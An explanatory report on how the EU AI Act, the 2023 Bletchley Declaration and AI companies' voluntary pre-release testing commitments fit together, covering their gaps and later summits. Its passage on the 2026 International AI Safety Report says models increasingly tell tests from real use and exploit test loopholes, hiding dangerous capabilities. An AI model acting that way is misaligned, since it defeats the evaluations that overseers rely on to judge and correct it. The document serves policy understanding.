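# The EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and voluntary testing commitments: how they fit together and what they leave uncovered

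## What are the three instruments, and why do they exist side by side?

The EU AI Act, the Bletchley Declaration and AI companies' voluntary testing commitments were three of the main instruments for governing advanced artificial intelligence at the end of 2024. The AI Act is a European Union law with rules for those who supply or use AI in the EU and fines for those who break them. The Bletchley Declaration is a statement in which 28 countries and the EU described the risks of the most capable AI and resolved to cooperate on them. They agreed on it at a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. In the testing commitments, companies promise to test new AI models for dangerous abilities before releasing them and, in some cases, to let government experts test them too.

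Nobody planned the three instruments as a single system, but one company can come under all of them. OpenAI, the American developer of ChatGPT, offers its models in Europe, so the Act applies to it. Its home government joined the Declaration, and OpenAI made promises of its own to the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### Binding and non-binding instruments

The AI Act is a binding instrument, meaning that it creates legal duties an authority or a court can enforce. The last line of its final article, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 113*, makes it "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so national parliaments do not have to pass it again before it applies. Each member state still had to name its supervisory authorities and adopt its own law on penalties, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation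 of the EU AI Act*.

A non-binding instrument states intentions or promises. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), governments "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", but the text contains no sanctions and sets up no enforcement body. The companies' promises have no more legal force than the declaration. *EU AI Act unpacked #12*, a comparison by the law firm Freshfields, classes the White House commitments as non-binding, and *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the American testing agreements of August 2024 as non-binding too.

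Such a promise can still change what a company does, because a company that skips a test it publicly promised will face questions. But no regulator can fine it under the pledge, and it may be unclear who should check that the test was done. A wire report in Claims Journal (2023) noted within days of the White House announcement that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them to account.

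### Regulating a use and regulating a model

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. An AI system is the product people use, which contains one or more models. The same model can be part of a homework helper, a hiring tool and a program that writes software. Legislators can place duties on anyone who sells AI for a particular use, such as hiring, or on anyone who releases a sufficiently powerful model, whatever others later build with it.

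The AI Act covers both AI systems and general-purpose models. As the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains, the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself. The Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts job applicants' CVs as an example of a high-risk use, and such a system is subject to strict duties even if its model is small and old. The Declaration touches on AI in housing, jobs and health, but its agenda for action concerns the most capable models. The voluntary testing commitments are almost entirely about models.

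Several terms recur in these texts, and they do not quite line up.

The Act uses *general-purpose AI model* to mean a model that can competently do many different tasks and that others can build into many products. The definition, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, excludes models still in research or development. The category is wide, since a model with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that has learned from a large amount of data should normally count under the Act's explanatory recitals.

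A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The term comes from the Bletchley and Seoul texts, not the Act. The Bletchley definition covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models of the day, so a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. The White House commitments had a narrower scope. Where they concern particular models, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits them to models more powerful than any already released, and it lists GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the released models. Those commitments therefore did not cover the models that had caused the alarm.

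The Act calls the most capable models *models with systemic risk*. The legal test, in wording very close to Bletchley's, is whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act also presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros, according to an estimate the Commission cites. A developer knows before training ends whether its model will pass this threshold. The threshold goes out of date as methods and chips improve, but the Commission can change it.

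The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, who uses a system professionally. If a software firm builds a CV-sorting tool on OpenAI's model and sells it to a bank, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software firm is the provider of the system, and the bank is the deployer. Each has different duties. A person who uses the tool for personal, non-professional activity has none of a deployer's duties, because the definition excludes such use.

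### Testing before release

*Pre-deployment testing* means checking a model for dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards before its release. The developer or outsiders can do this testing. They might test whether the model can find and exploit software flaws, or whether it gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. Much of this work is red-teaming, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

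A *government testing institute* is a public body with the technical staff to be one of those outsiders. The UK institute was launched at the Bletchley summit as the AI Safety Institute and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It describes itself as a research organisation within a government department and lists testing leading systems before their public release as part of its work. Its American counterpart, the US testing centre, belongs to the Department of Commerce. It was called the US AI Safety Institute in 2024 and has changed its name twice since. Both bodies were set up to study models. Unlike a drug regulator, which can refuse to license a medicine, neither institute had the power to keep a model off the market in 2024, and each depended on developers for access.

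### From July 2023 to August 2024

- **21 July 2023.** Seven companies made eight voluntary commitments at the White House, the first of them on internal and external red-teaming. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **12 September 2023.** Eight more companies joined, as announced in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
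- **30 October 2023.** President Biden signed the order that appeared two days later as the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). On the same day the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, as ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported.
- **1 and 2 November 2023.** Governments issued the Declaration on the first day of the Bletchley summit. On the second, a smaller group backed testing before and after release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the EU, without China, alongside the leaders of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
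- **December 2023.** EU negotiators reached a compromise on the AI Act.
- **21 May 2024.** Sixteen companies, among them Zhipu.ai of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the risks they test for and what they do about them. The signatories are in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024); four more had joined by December 2025, by the count in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).
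- **1 August 2024.** The AI Act entered into force.
- **29 August 2024.** OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements giving the US testing centre access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST is the standards agency that housed the centre.

### Why they grew separately

The Act is by far the oldest of the three projects, although it arrived near the end of this sequence of dates. The legal scholar Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, traces it to a 2018 EU strategy and a February 2020 white paper. The Commission published a full draft in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT's release.

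According to Smuha, the EU had two reasons to legislate. Existing law left gaps in the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. If member states filled those gaps with their own rules, companies would face a different regime in each country, which would break up the single market. The EU responded with an approach it already used for toys and medical devices. Smuha calls the Act "product safety legislation at heart", with stricter requirements before sale for systems that pose more risk.

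Product-safety law works best when a product has a specific purpose, as a CV sorter does, because regulators can then assess what goes wrong when it fails. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could draft a contract or explain a chemical reaction. The draft AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT, so EU legislators added one during the negotiations.

Governments outside the EU had no draft law to amend, and they wanted something quickly. The foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". A declaration needs only a text that the governments present can accept, and companies can make voluntary commitments without waiting for legislation. The White House obtained its first set of these commitments eight months after ChatGPT's release.

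The White House also presented the commitments as temporary. The companies intended them to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, and the White House described them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations and, in September, as a "bridge to government action". By the end of 2024 Congress had passed no law imposing such obligations. The executive order came closest. It created no new legislation, as lawyers at Covington & Burling pointed out in PLC Magazine (2023), but it required developers of certain powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

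Five days after the summit closed, the UK government confirmed in the King's Speech, which sets out the laws planned for the coming year, that it would not introduce AI legislation and would leave the matter to existing regulators. The Declaration's signatories had recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so the EU's plan to legislate and the UK's decision not to were both consistent with the Declaration.

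The three instruments were never completely separate. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models was as much a response to ChatGPT as the summit was, and negotiators settled it a month after Bletchley. The texts also draw on each other. AGORA's archived copy of the Seoul commitments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats most of the White House list in nearly the same words, and NIST presented its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as building on the earlier promises. But the three had no common authority and no rule on how a test under one should count under another.

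### The position at the end of 2024

The table uses the dates in the Act as adopted. The fines are those given by Smuha and the Commission.

| | EU AI Act | Bletchley Declaration | Company promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is bound** | Providers that supply the EU market, wherever they are based; deployers in the EU, and deployers elsewhere if the output is used in the EU | Nobody in law; 29 countries (New Zealand joined in October 2024) and the EU stated intentions | Nobody in law; the White House and Seoul signatories made public pledges, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed US testing agreements |
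| **What is covered** | Certain uses of AI, and general-purpose models, with extra duties for models with systemic risk | Risks from frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation | New models at or above the frontier |
| **When the duty arises** | Not yet: bans from February 2025, model duties from August 2025, most other duties from August 2026 | No duty; governments planned further summits | Before a new model's release; Seoul safety frameworks due by early 2025 |
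| **Who checks** | National authorities for most systems; the AI Office, part of the European Commission, for general-purpose models | Nobody | The companies themselves; the UK institute and US testing centre where a developer gives access |
| **What follows a breach** | Once the powers apply, fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; for model providers, up to €15 million or 3% | Nothing | No legal penalty under the pledge |

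At the end of 2024, the EU AI Act, the only binding instrument of the three, did not yet require anyone to test anything. A government institute could get access to a new model before its public release only if the developer agreed.

Amendments in 2026 have since moved some of the Act's dates. The European Commission now lists December 2027 as the start for high-risk uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025 as planned, but the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*.

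## What did governments agree at Bletchley, and what came of it?

The Bletchley Declaration opens with the benefits AI could bring in fields such as health, education and clean energy. The governments then acknowledged risks in everyday uses of AI before turning to frontier models, the part the text is best known for. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models.

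The governments said that harm could come from deliberate misuse, such as using a model to break into a computer network, or from a model doing something its developers and users never wanted, which they called an issue of control "relating to alignment with human intent". They were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and added that frontier systems might amplify disinformation. They thought these risks arose partly because nobody fully understands what the models can do, which makes their capabilities hard to predict.

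The Bletchley Declaration does not require companies to do anything. It states that developers of frontier AI bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for keeping their systems safe, partly by testing and evaluating them. The wording on transparency is weaker still, since the governments only "encourage" everyone involved to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans to measure, monitor and mitigate harmful capabilities. A company could satisfy that by publishing a plan and keeping its test results private. The declaration also doesn't specify whether the plan should go to the public, a regulator or anyone else.

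The governments set themselves a two-part agenda. They would identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them, updating it as models improved. Each country would develop its own "risk-based policies", which might cover transparency by companies, ways of measuring models, tools for safety testing and expertise inside government. The governments also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

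### Who agreed to it

The official list, which the UK government published with the Declaration, names the countries "represented" at the summit and carries no signatures. It has 29 entries, one of which is the European Union, so 28 countries agreed to the Declaration in November 2023. New Zealand became the 29th a year later. Press counts varied a little. *Britain publishes 'Bletchley Declaration' on AI safety*, a Reuters report (James and Suleiman, 2023), gave 28 countries and the EU, while Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) gave "twenty-eight governments". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, spoke of "more than 25 countries".

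The UK government, which hosted the summit, emphasised in its press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), that China and the United States had joined the same agreement, because the industry is concentrated in those two countries. An agreement on frontier models that excluded either one would have left out many of the developers it concerned. The UN's scientific panel on AI estimated in 2026 that the United States holds roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, as reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

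The G20, which includes the United States and China, had agreed principles on AI before the Bletchley Declaration, drawing on a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Silicon UK therefore overstated the Declaration's novelty when it called it the first international declaration on AI. In 2023 the United States and China signed the same description of catastrophic risk for the first time, but China was not part of the smaller group that backed government testing of models the next day.

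### What the text leaves out

A government that joined the Declaration and then did nothing would not have broken it. The case for calling it empty rests on that.

The Declaration defines frontier AI only by comparison with other models and sets no measurable threshold, so two governments could disagree about whether a given model counts without either being wrong. The governments did not say how dangerous a model must be before its developer should hold it back, or what an adequate safety test would involve. The only date they set was 2024, when they hoped to meet again, and they gave nobody the job of checking progress. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times, including where the governments resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks.

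People at the summit discussed firmer measures. According to *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (UK government, 2023), several participants thought that voluntary commitments would need a legal footing in due course. Participants also suggested that governments might, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone proved it safe, which would create "gates" a model had to pass before release. They also suggested that governments test models early in training, set standards for how often a model may fail, and require an "infallible off-switch" for AI in critical infrastructure. They left these ideas for the later summits in South Korea and France.

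In a comment on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader praised the number and importance of the countries involved but hoped that "international agreements with teeth" would follow.

British ministers defended the declaration as only a beginning. On the day, Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, said Bletchley "marks the start of a long road ahead", and the government promised that the summit would "kickstart an enduring process". That defence is fair if institutions did follow, and did so because of the declaration.

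### The UK institute

The UK institute, usually the first result credited to Bletchley, would probably exist even if the governments there had agreed on nothing. Sunak announced it about a week before the summit, and the Declaration does not mention it. The summit did help the institute in practice, because companies that attended committed to working with it on testing their models before release.

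The UK government launched the institute to examine risks ranging from social harms, such as bias and misinformation, to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government replaced "safety" in the institute's name with the narrower "security". That month it also refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, partly because it found the text weak on national security. Both decisions suggest a shift in focus towards misuse and threats to the state and away from AI's wider social effects.

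The institute, under its new name, still does much of the administrative work of the Bletchley process. Its staff run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report with Mila, a research institute in Quebec, and the UK coordinates the network of testing institutes.

### The network of institutes

Governments founded that network in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten were at Bletchley. China also attended but is not a member, so the network falls short of the "internationally inclusive" one described in the Declaration.

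The network dropped the word "safety" from its name as well. Members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The AI Security Institute described the change as a renewed focus on the science behind evaluation. The United States stayed in the network, and its testing centre hosted the San Diego meeting, although the administration had little enthusiasm for international AI rules. NIST (2026) stated that the centre would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions, as well as for rigorous measurement.

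The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first joint guidance, which the UK institute summarised in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (AISI, 2026). The guidance is for third-party evaluators, meaning testers who work for neither the developer nor its customers. It covers how to define what a test is for and choose suitable benchmarks, and how to keep logs and find errors. It also deals with two technical problems that can make test results misleading:

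- **Comparability.** Two teams can test the same model and get different scores because they ran it with different settings or marked the answers differently. The guidance asks evaluators to attend to both.
- **Elicitation.** A model may do badly on a test because the tester gave it poor instructions or too few tools. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance the model is capable of, and a tester who neglects it can mistake a dangerous model for a harmless one.

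Three members also published papers on questions that the guidance leaves open. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, since a model can behave differently once it is part of a product. Canada's institute argued for being as open as possible about test methods, except for details that would help an attacker, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute wrote about what to test first when time and money are short, and recommended asking which decision the result will inform. The network plans to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

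All this is useful to people who test models, and it comes close to the "tools for safety testing" in the Declaration's agenda, but it took almost three years. The network also has no say over whether anyone gets to test a model, since access still depends on the developer or on national rules.

### The International AI Safety Report

The report is the result most clearly traceable to Bletchley. On the summit's second day, the countries attending agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, and the UK's technology department commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025. The second is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

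More than 30 people wrote the second edition, most of them from universities and research organisations, and over 100 experts contributed. Governments take part through an advisory panel. According to Bengio's website, 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say. The writers make no policy recommendations.

The 29 countries on the panel are the same 29 that have joined the Declaration, except that the panel includes Mexico instead of the United States. China nominated a member. The report is meant to give governments a shared view of the risks, but the United States, which has the most frontier developers, backed the first edition and declined to back the second. The second edition still draws heavily on American expertise, with writers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT and reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic,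 Meta and Microsoft.

Bengio and colleagues found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some into law. They cited the EU AI Act, a South Korean act with requirements for "high-impact" AI in critical sectors, and a Californian law on safety frameworks and incident reports. They considered it too early to judge in detail whether these laws change what companies do or reduce harm. Their evidence stops before December 2025, eight months before the EU could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

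The governments at Bletchley had counted on testing, but Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models now more often distinguished a test from real use and exploited loopholes in the test, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. The governments had also encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce risks. Two years later, Bengio and colleagues found, policymakers still had only limited information about how developers test and monitor their models, or how well the safeguards work.

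The International AI Safety Report says governments face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in bad rules, but one that waits for proof may act only after the harm has occurred. The report can reduce the uncertainty behind this choice, but by design it does not recommend which risk to take.

The best available sign that anyone has used this report is indirect. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI in July 2026, where participants saw different international bodies converging on a similar list of risks. The participants credited this partly to this report and to a newer one from the UN's scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa. This is an impression among specialists, and agreeing on a list of risks is some way from agreeing on what to do about them. Still, a shared scientific understanding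 was the first half of the Bletchley agenda, and on that half the defence of the Declaration holds up well.

The Bletchley Declaration left each country to choose its own policies, so it is hard to point to a national law that exists because of it. The EU had drafted its AI Act well before the summit, and within weeks of the summit the UK ruled out an AI law of its own in the short term.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

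The firmer ideas from Bletchley were supposed to come back at later summits. The table shows who endorsed the main government texts at each.

| Summit | Endorsed by | United States | United Kingdom | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bletchley Park, November 2023** | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined later | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Seoul, May 2024** | Leaders' declaration: 10 countries and the EU; ministers' statement: 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
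| **Paris, February 2025** | 61 countries and regional blocs | No | No | Yes |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | 86 countries and two international organisations at adoption | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Seoul summit stayed closest to the original subject. Its leaders' declaration came from the ten countries and the EU that had backed testing at Bletchley. In the ministers' statement, a larger group agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's risks become severe. Identifying that point would have filled one of the gaps in the Bletchley text. China endorsed neither document. Companies made their safety commitments in a separate text.

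The French hosts called their meeting the AI Action Summit and gave it a broader theme. Its declaration was on "inclusive and sustainable" AI and set no thresholds for severe risk. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* lists China, India, Japan, Australia and Canada among the 61 signatories. France also used the summit to attract business, and announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion, according to *France’s AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

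The United Kingdom, which had hosted Bletchley fifteen months earlier, and the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, refused to sign the Paris summit's main declaration. Their reasons had little in common. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported the British objection that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal with national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, argued against regulation in general, warning the summit that over-regulation could hold the industry back.

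The United States and the United Kingdom both came back in New Delhi. ThePrint (2026) lists them among those endorsing the New Delhi Declaration, along with China. It also lists Russia, which had not been at Bletchley. Reports differ on the number of endorsements, probably mostly because of timing. When the declaration came out on 21 February 2026, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) gave 86 countries and two international organisations. That matches the total of 88 in other reports that day, if the two organisations are the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a total of 91. India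 was openly seeking endorsements. The day before the declaration came out, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters that "we are just trying to maximize the number", as Common Dreams reported.

The New Delhi declaration reached those numbers at the expense of content. Secure and trustworthy AI is one of its seven pillars, alongside others such as wider access to AI, economic growth, science and skills. According to Daily Sabah, the declaration includes no concrete commitments and points instead to voluntary initiatives such as pooling research capacity across countries. A government that had objected to regulation in Paris could therefore endorse it without changing its position.

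The hosts' preferences are one reason for this drift. Another is that the summits grew from 28 countries to nearly 90 and took in many governments whose main worry is being left without advanced AI. Before the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, it collected more than 1,500 written submissions on what the priorities should be. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only kind of participant to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most of the other groups put safety first.

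The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Switzerland wants to give developing countries a larger role in AI and to bring standard-setting closer to science and practical use, as La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported. Albert Rösti, the minister who announced the dates, also wants AI governance to be "operational", which none of the four declarations so far has been.

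## What did AI companies promise about testing before release?

AI companies' promises about testing are in four texts from July 2023 to August 2024, which are more detailed than the Bletchley Declaration. Most of the promises are qualified, and a phrase like "as appropriate" can determine whether a company has promised anything.

### The White House, July 2023

In the first commitment in the White House text, companies promised "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems", with a testing regime "for all major public releases of new models within scope". Testers were to look closely at whether a model makes it easier to build biological, chemical or radiological weapons, or can find or exploit software flaws. They were also to examine what it can do when connected to tools or physical equipment, whether it can copy itself, and whether it discriminates.

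The government's fact sheet summarizing the commitments, which survives as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), says the companies commit to testing their systems "before their release", but the red-teaming clause of the full text doesn't include those words. The companies almost certainly meant to test before release, since the introduction refers to making products safe before the public gets them, and the clause on reporting mentions tests of a model's "fitness for deployment". But the text doesn't specify how early testing must begin or how long it must last.

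The term "external" is also vague. The companies promised to draw on "independent domain experts", but they could choose those experts, set their terms and decide how much of the model to show them. The promises did not give any government body the right to test.

For each significant new model within scope, the companies promised to publish a report on its limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing. The report should also cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose". That exception is reasonable because a detailed account of how a model helped with a weapon could help someone build one. But the company decides when the exception applies, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it left something out for safety or for its own convenience.

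The largest gap is that none of the eight numbered commitments is a promise to delay or withhold a model, whatever the tests find. Suppose a company found that its new model gave real help with a biological weapon, published a report with the details removed, and released the model anyway. It would have gone against the introduction, which gives companies "a duty to make sure their products are safe", but it would not have broken any of the numbered commitments.

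Eight more companies made commitments in September 2023, according to the White House: the software firms Adobe, IBM, Palantir and Salesforce, the chipmaker Nvidia, and the AI companies Cohere, Scale AI and Stability. Apple became the sixteenth company to make commitments in July 2024, as Reuters' *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks* reported.

### Bletchley Park, 2 November 2023

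The UK government, as chair of the meeting, wrote the testing statement from the second day of the Bletchley summit to record what the participants had "recognised" and "acknowledged". It carries no signatures. The participants included the EU and the governments of Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI of France, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Neither China's government nor any Chinese company is on this list.

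The participants agreed that frontier models should be tested before and after deployment, especially for dangers to national security and public safety and for significant harms to society. Developers have a responsibility to "devise and conduct safety testing". Governments "recognise their increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on models developed in their own countries. Under this arrangement, the United States would see that OpenAI's models are tested, and France would do the same for Mistral's. Other countries where people use a model might receive the results, "where sharing can be done safely, securely and appropriately". The statement contains no promise to make the results public.

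In the statement, the companies recognise the importance of working with governments on testing, but none undertakes to hand over a model. The passages on external evaluation describe what governments will do. People have read more into the statement than its words support. The UK government announced that governments and companies had agreed "a plan for safety testing of frontier AI models". Table.Media's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) went further and reported that leading developers had agreed to have new models independently tested before they reached the market.

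AI companies may well have promised access for testing before release at the Bletchley summit, but outside its statement on testing. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, four major developers agreed there to open their systems to testing before deployment, though Politico reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the UK AI Safety Institute that access. The testing statement does little to settle whether the three companies broke a promise, because it does not specify which models a company should hand over, when, or on what terms.

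The UK institute's first task was to have an evaluation process ready in time for the next generation of models, including some that companies planned to deploy in 2024.

### Seoul, May 2024

All seven original White House companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. The other nine signatories were Cohere, IBM, Mistral AI and xAI; Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea; G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates; and Zhipu.ai from China. MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known outside China, is on neither list.

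These commitments go further than the White House ones because they connect the result of a test to a decision. AGORA's copy of the text sets out a procedure that runs roughly as follows:

1. The company sets thresholds at which a severe risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It can define a threshold by what the model can do, by an estimate of the risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people will use the model. It explains how it chose the threshold and gives examples of situations it would find intolerable.
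2. The company assesses the model against those thresholds before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training". It considers the model's abilities, the context of use and how well the safeguards work. It also monitors how close the model is to crossing a threshold.
3. The company reduces the risk, for example by changing how the model behaves or by tightening security around its unreleased weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.
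4. The company continues to develop or deploy the model only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no mitigation can achieve that, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model with which an amateur could shut down a hospital's computer network. It tests a new model and finds that it crosses this threshold, so it trains the model to refuse such requests, adds monitoring that blocks suspicious accounts, and tests again. If amateurs now fail, the company may release the model, even though the underlying ability is still there. If amateurs still succeed and the company has no more safeguards to add, it has promised not to release the model. The threshold therefore limits the risk that remains after mitigation, so even an extremely capable model can pass.

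Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government only "as appropriate", and decides whether a model has crossed one. Two companies could set different thresholds for the same danger, so one would have to withhold a model that the other could release. Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, called for "interoperable" thresholds in a comment that the UK government published with the announcement.

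A company can also change its thresholds, because the Seoul text allows approaches that "may evolve", provided the company publicly explains the change and its reasons. A developer whose model was about to cross a threshold could therefore raise the threshold first, which would be embarrassing but within the terms.

Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president for global affairs, welcomed this flexibility, arguing that the field was changing quickly and methods should change with the science. This was reasonable in 2024, when nobody had an established way of measuring many of these risks. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to "help the public to judge whether individual companies are doing enough for safety". A published threshold gives critics a commitment to hold a company to, and a company that lowers its standards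 has to do so publicly.

Garfinkel's argument depends on how much the companies publish. They promised to publish their safety frameworks and to be open about how they implement them. They may withhold information that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and each company weighs that benefit itself. Companies should still share the more detailed information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

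The wording on outside testers is especially weak. Companies promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part in assessing their models, and a company could satisfy that by explaining that none do. That would be hard to reconcile with another passage, in which the signatories affirm "internal and external red-teaming" as current best practice. Neither passage gives any specific outsider access to a given model.

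The promise "not to develop" a model has a similar weakness. It applies earlier than a promise about release, which matters if someone could steal the model or the company could lose control of it internally. But the companies only have to assess a model during training when they consider that appropriate, and a company that tests only the finished model will learn too late that it should have stopped building it.

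When the companies announced their commitment to halt dangerous models, Yoshua Bengio, chair of the International AI Safety Report, singled it out for praise. He added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany the voluntary promises.

### The American agreements, August 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding that gave the US testing centre access to their "major new models" before and after release. According to NIST, the centre and the companies would also research together how to measure the models' capabilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The centre planned to work closely with the UK institute in suggesting safety improvements to both companies.

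This is much more concrete than the Bletchley statement, since the companies, the tester and the stage of testing are all clear. But NIST's announcement doesn't define a "major" model, set a minimum time for testing or list the tests. It also mentions no plan to publish the results and no obligation on the companies to act on what the centre tells them. On those terms, a company could have handed over a model a week before launch and released it on schedule whatever the testers found.

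### The G7 code and the OECD reports

In addition to these company promises, the G7 governments agreed a code in October 2023. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, contains 11 actions that the G7 governments "call on" developers to follow. Companies, universities and public bodies can endorse it.

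Under the first action in the G7 code, developers should use "diverse internal and independent external testing measures" at several points in a system's life, particularly before deployment. Much of the list of dangers comes almost word for word from the White House commitments, including the remark that a model's hacking skills might also be useful for defence. The G7 added other dangers, including models that train other models and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "an entire city". Developers should also publish a report on every significant new release, with details of the evaluations and the results of red-teaming.

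Under the code, developers should not develop or deploy advanced systems in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This sounds as strong as the Seoul promise and covers more kinds of harm. But the code sets no threshold for a "substantial" risk and no procedure for deciding when a system meets it, so a developer could always conclude that its own risks were below the threshold.

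The G7 governments promised to look for ways to monitor whether organisations follow the code, and gave the work to the OECD. In February 2025 the OECD opened a voluntary scheme, described in its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. Thirteen companies initially pledged to take part, and Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.

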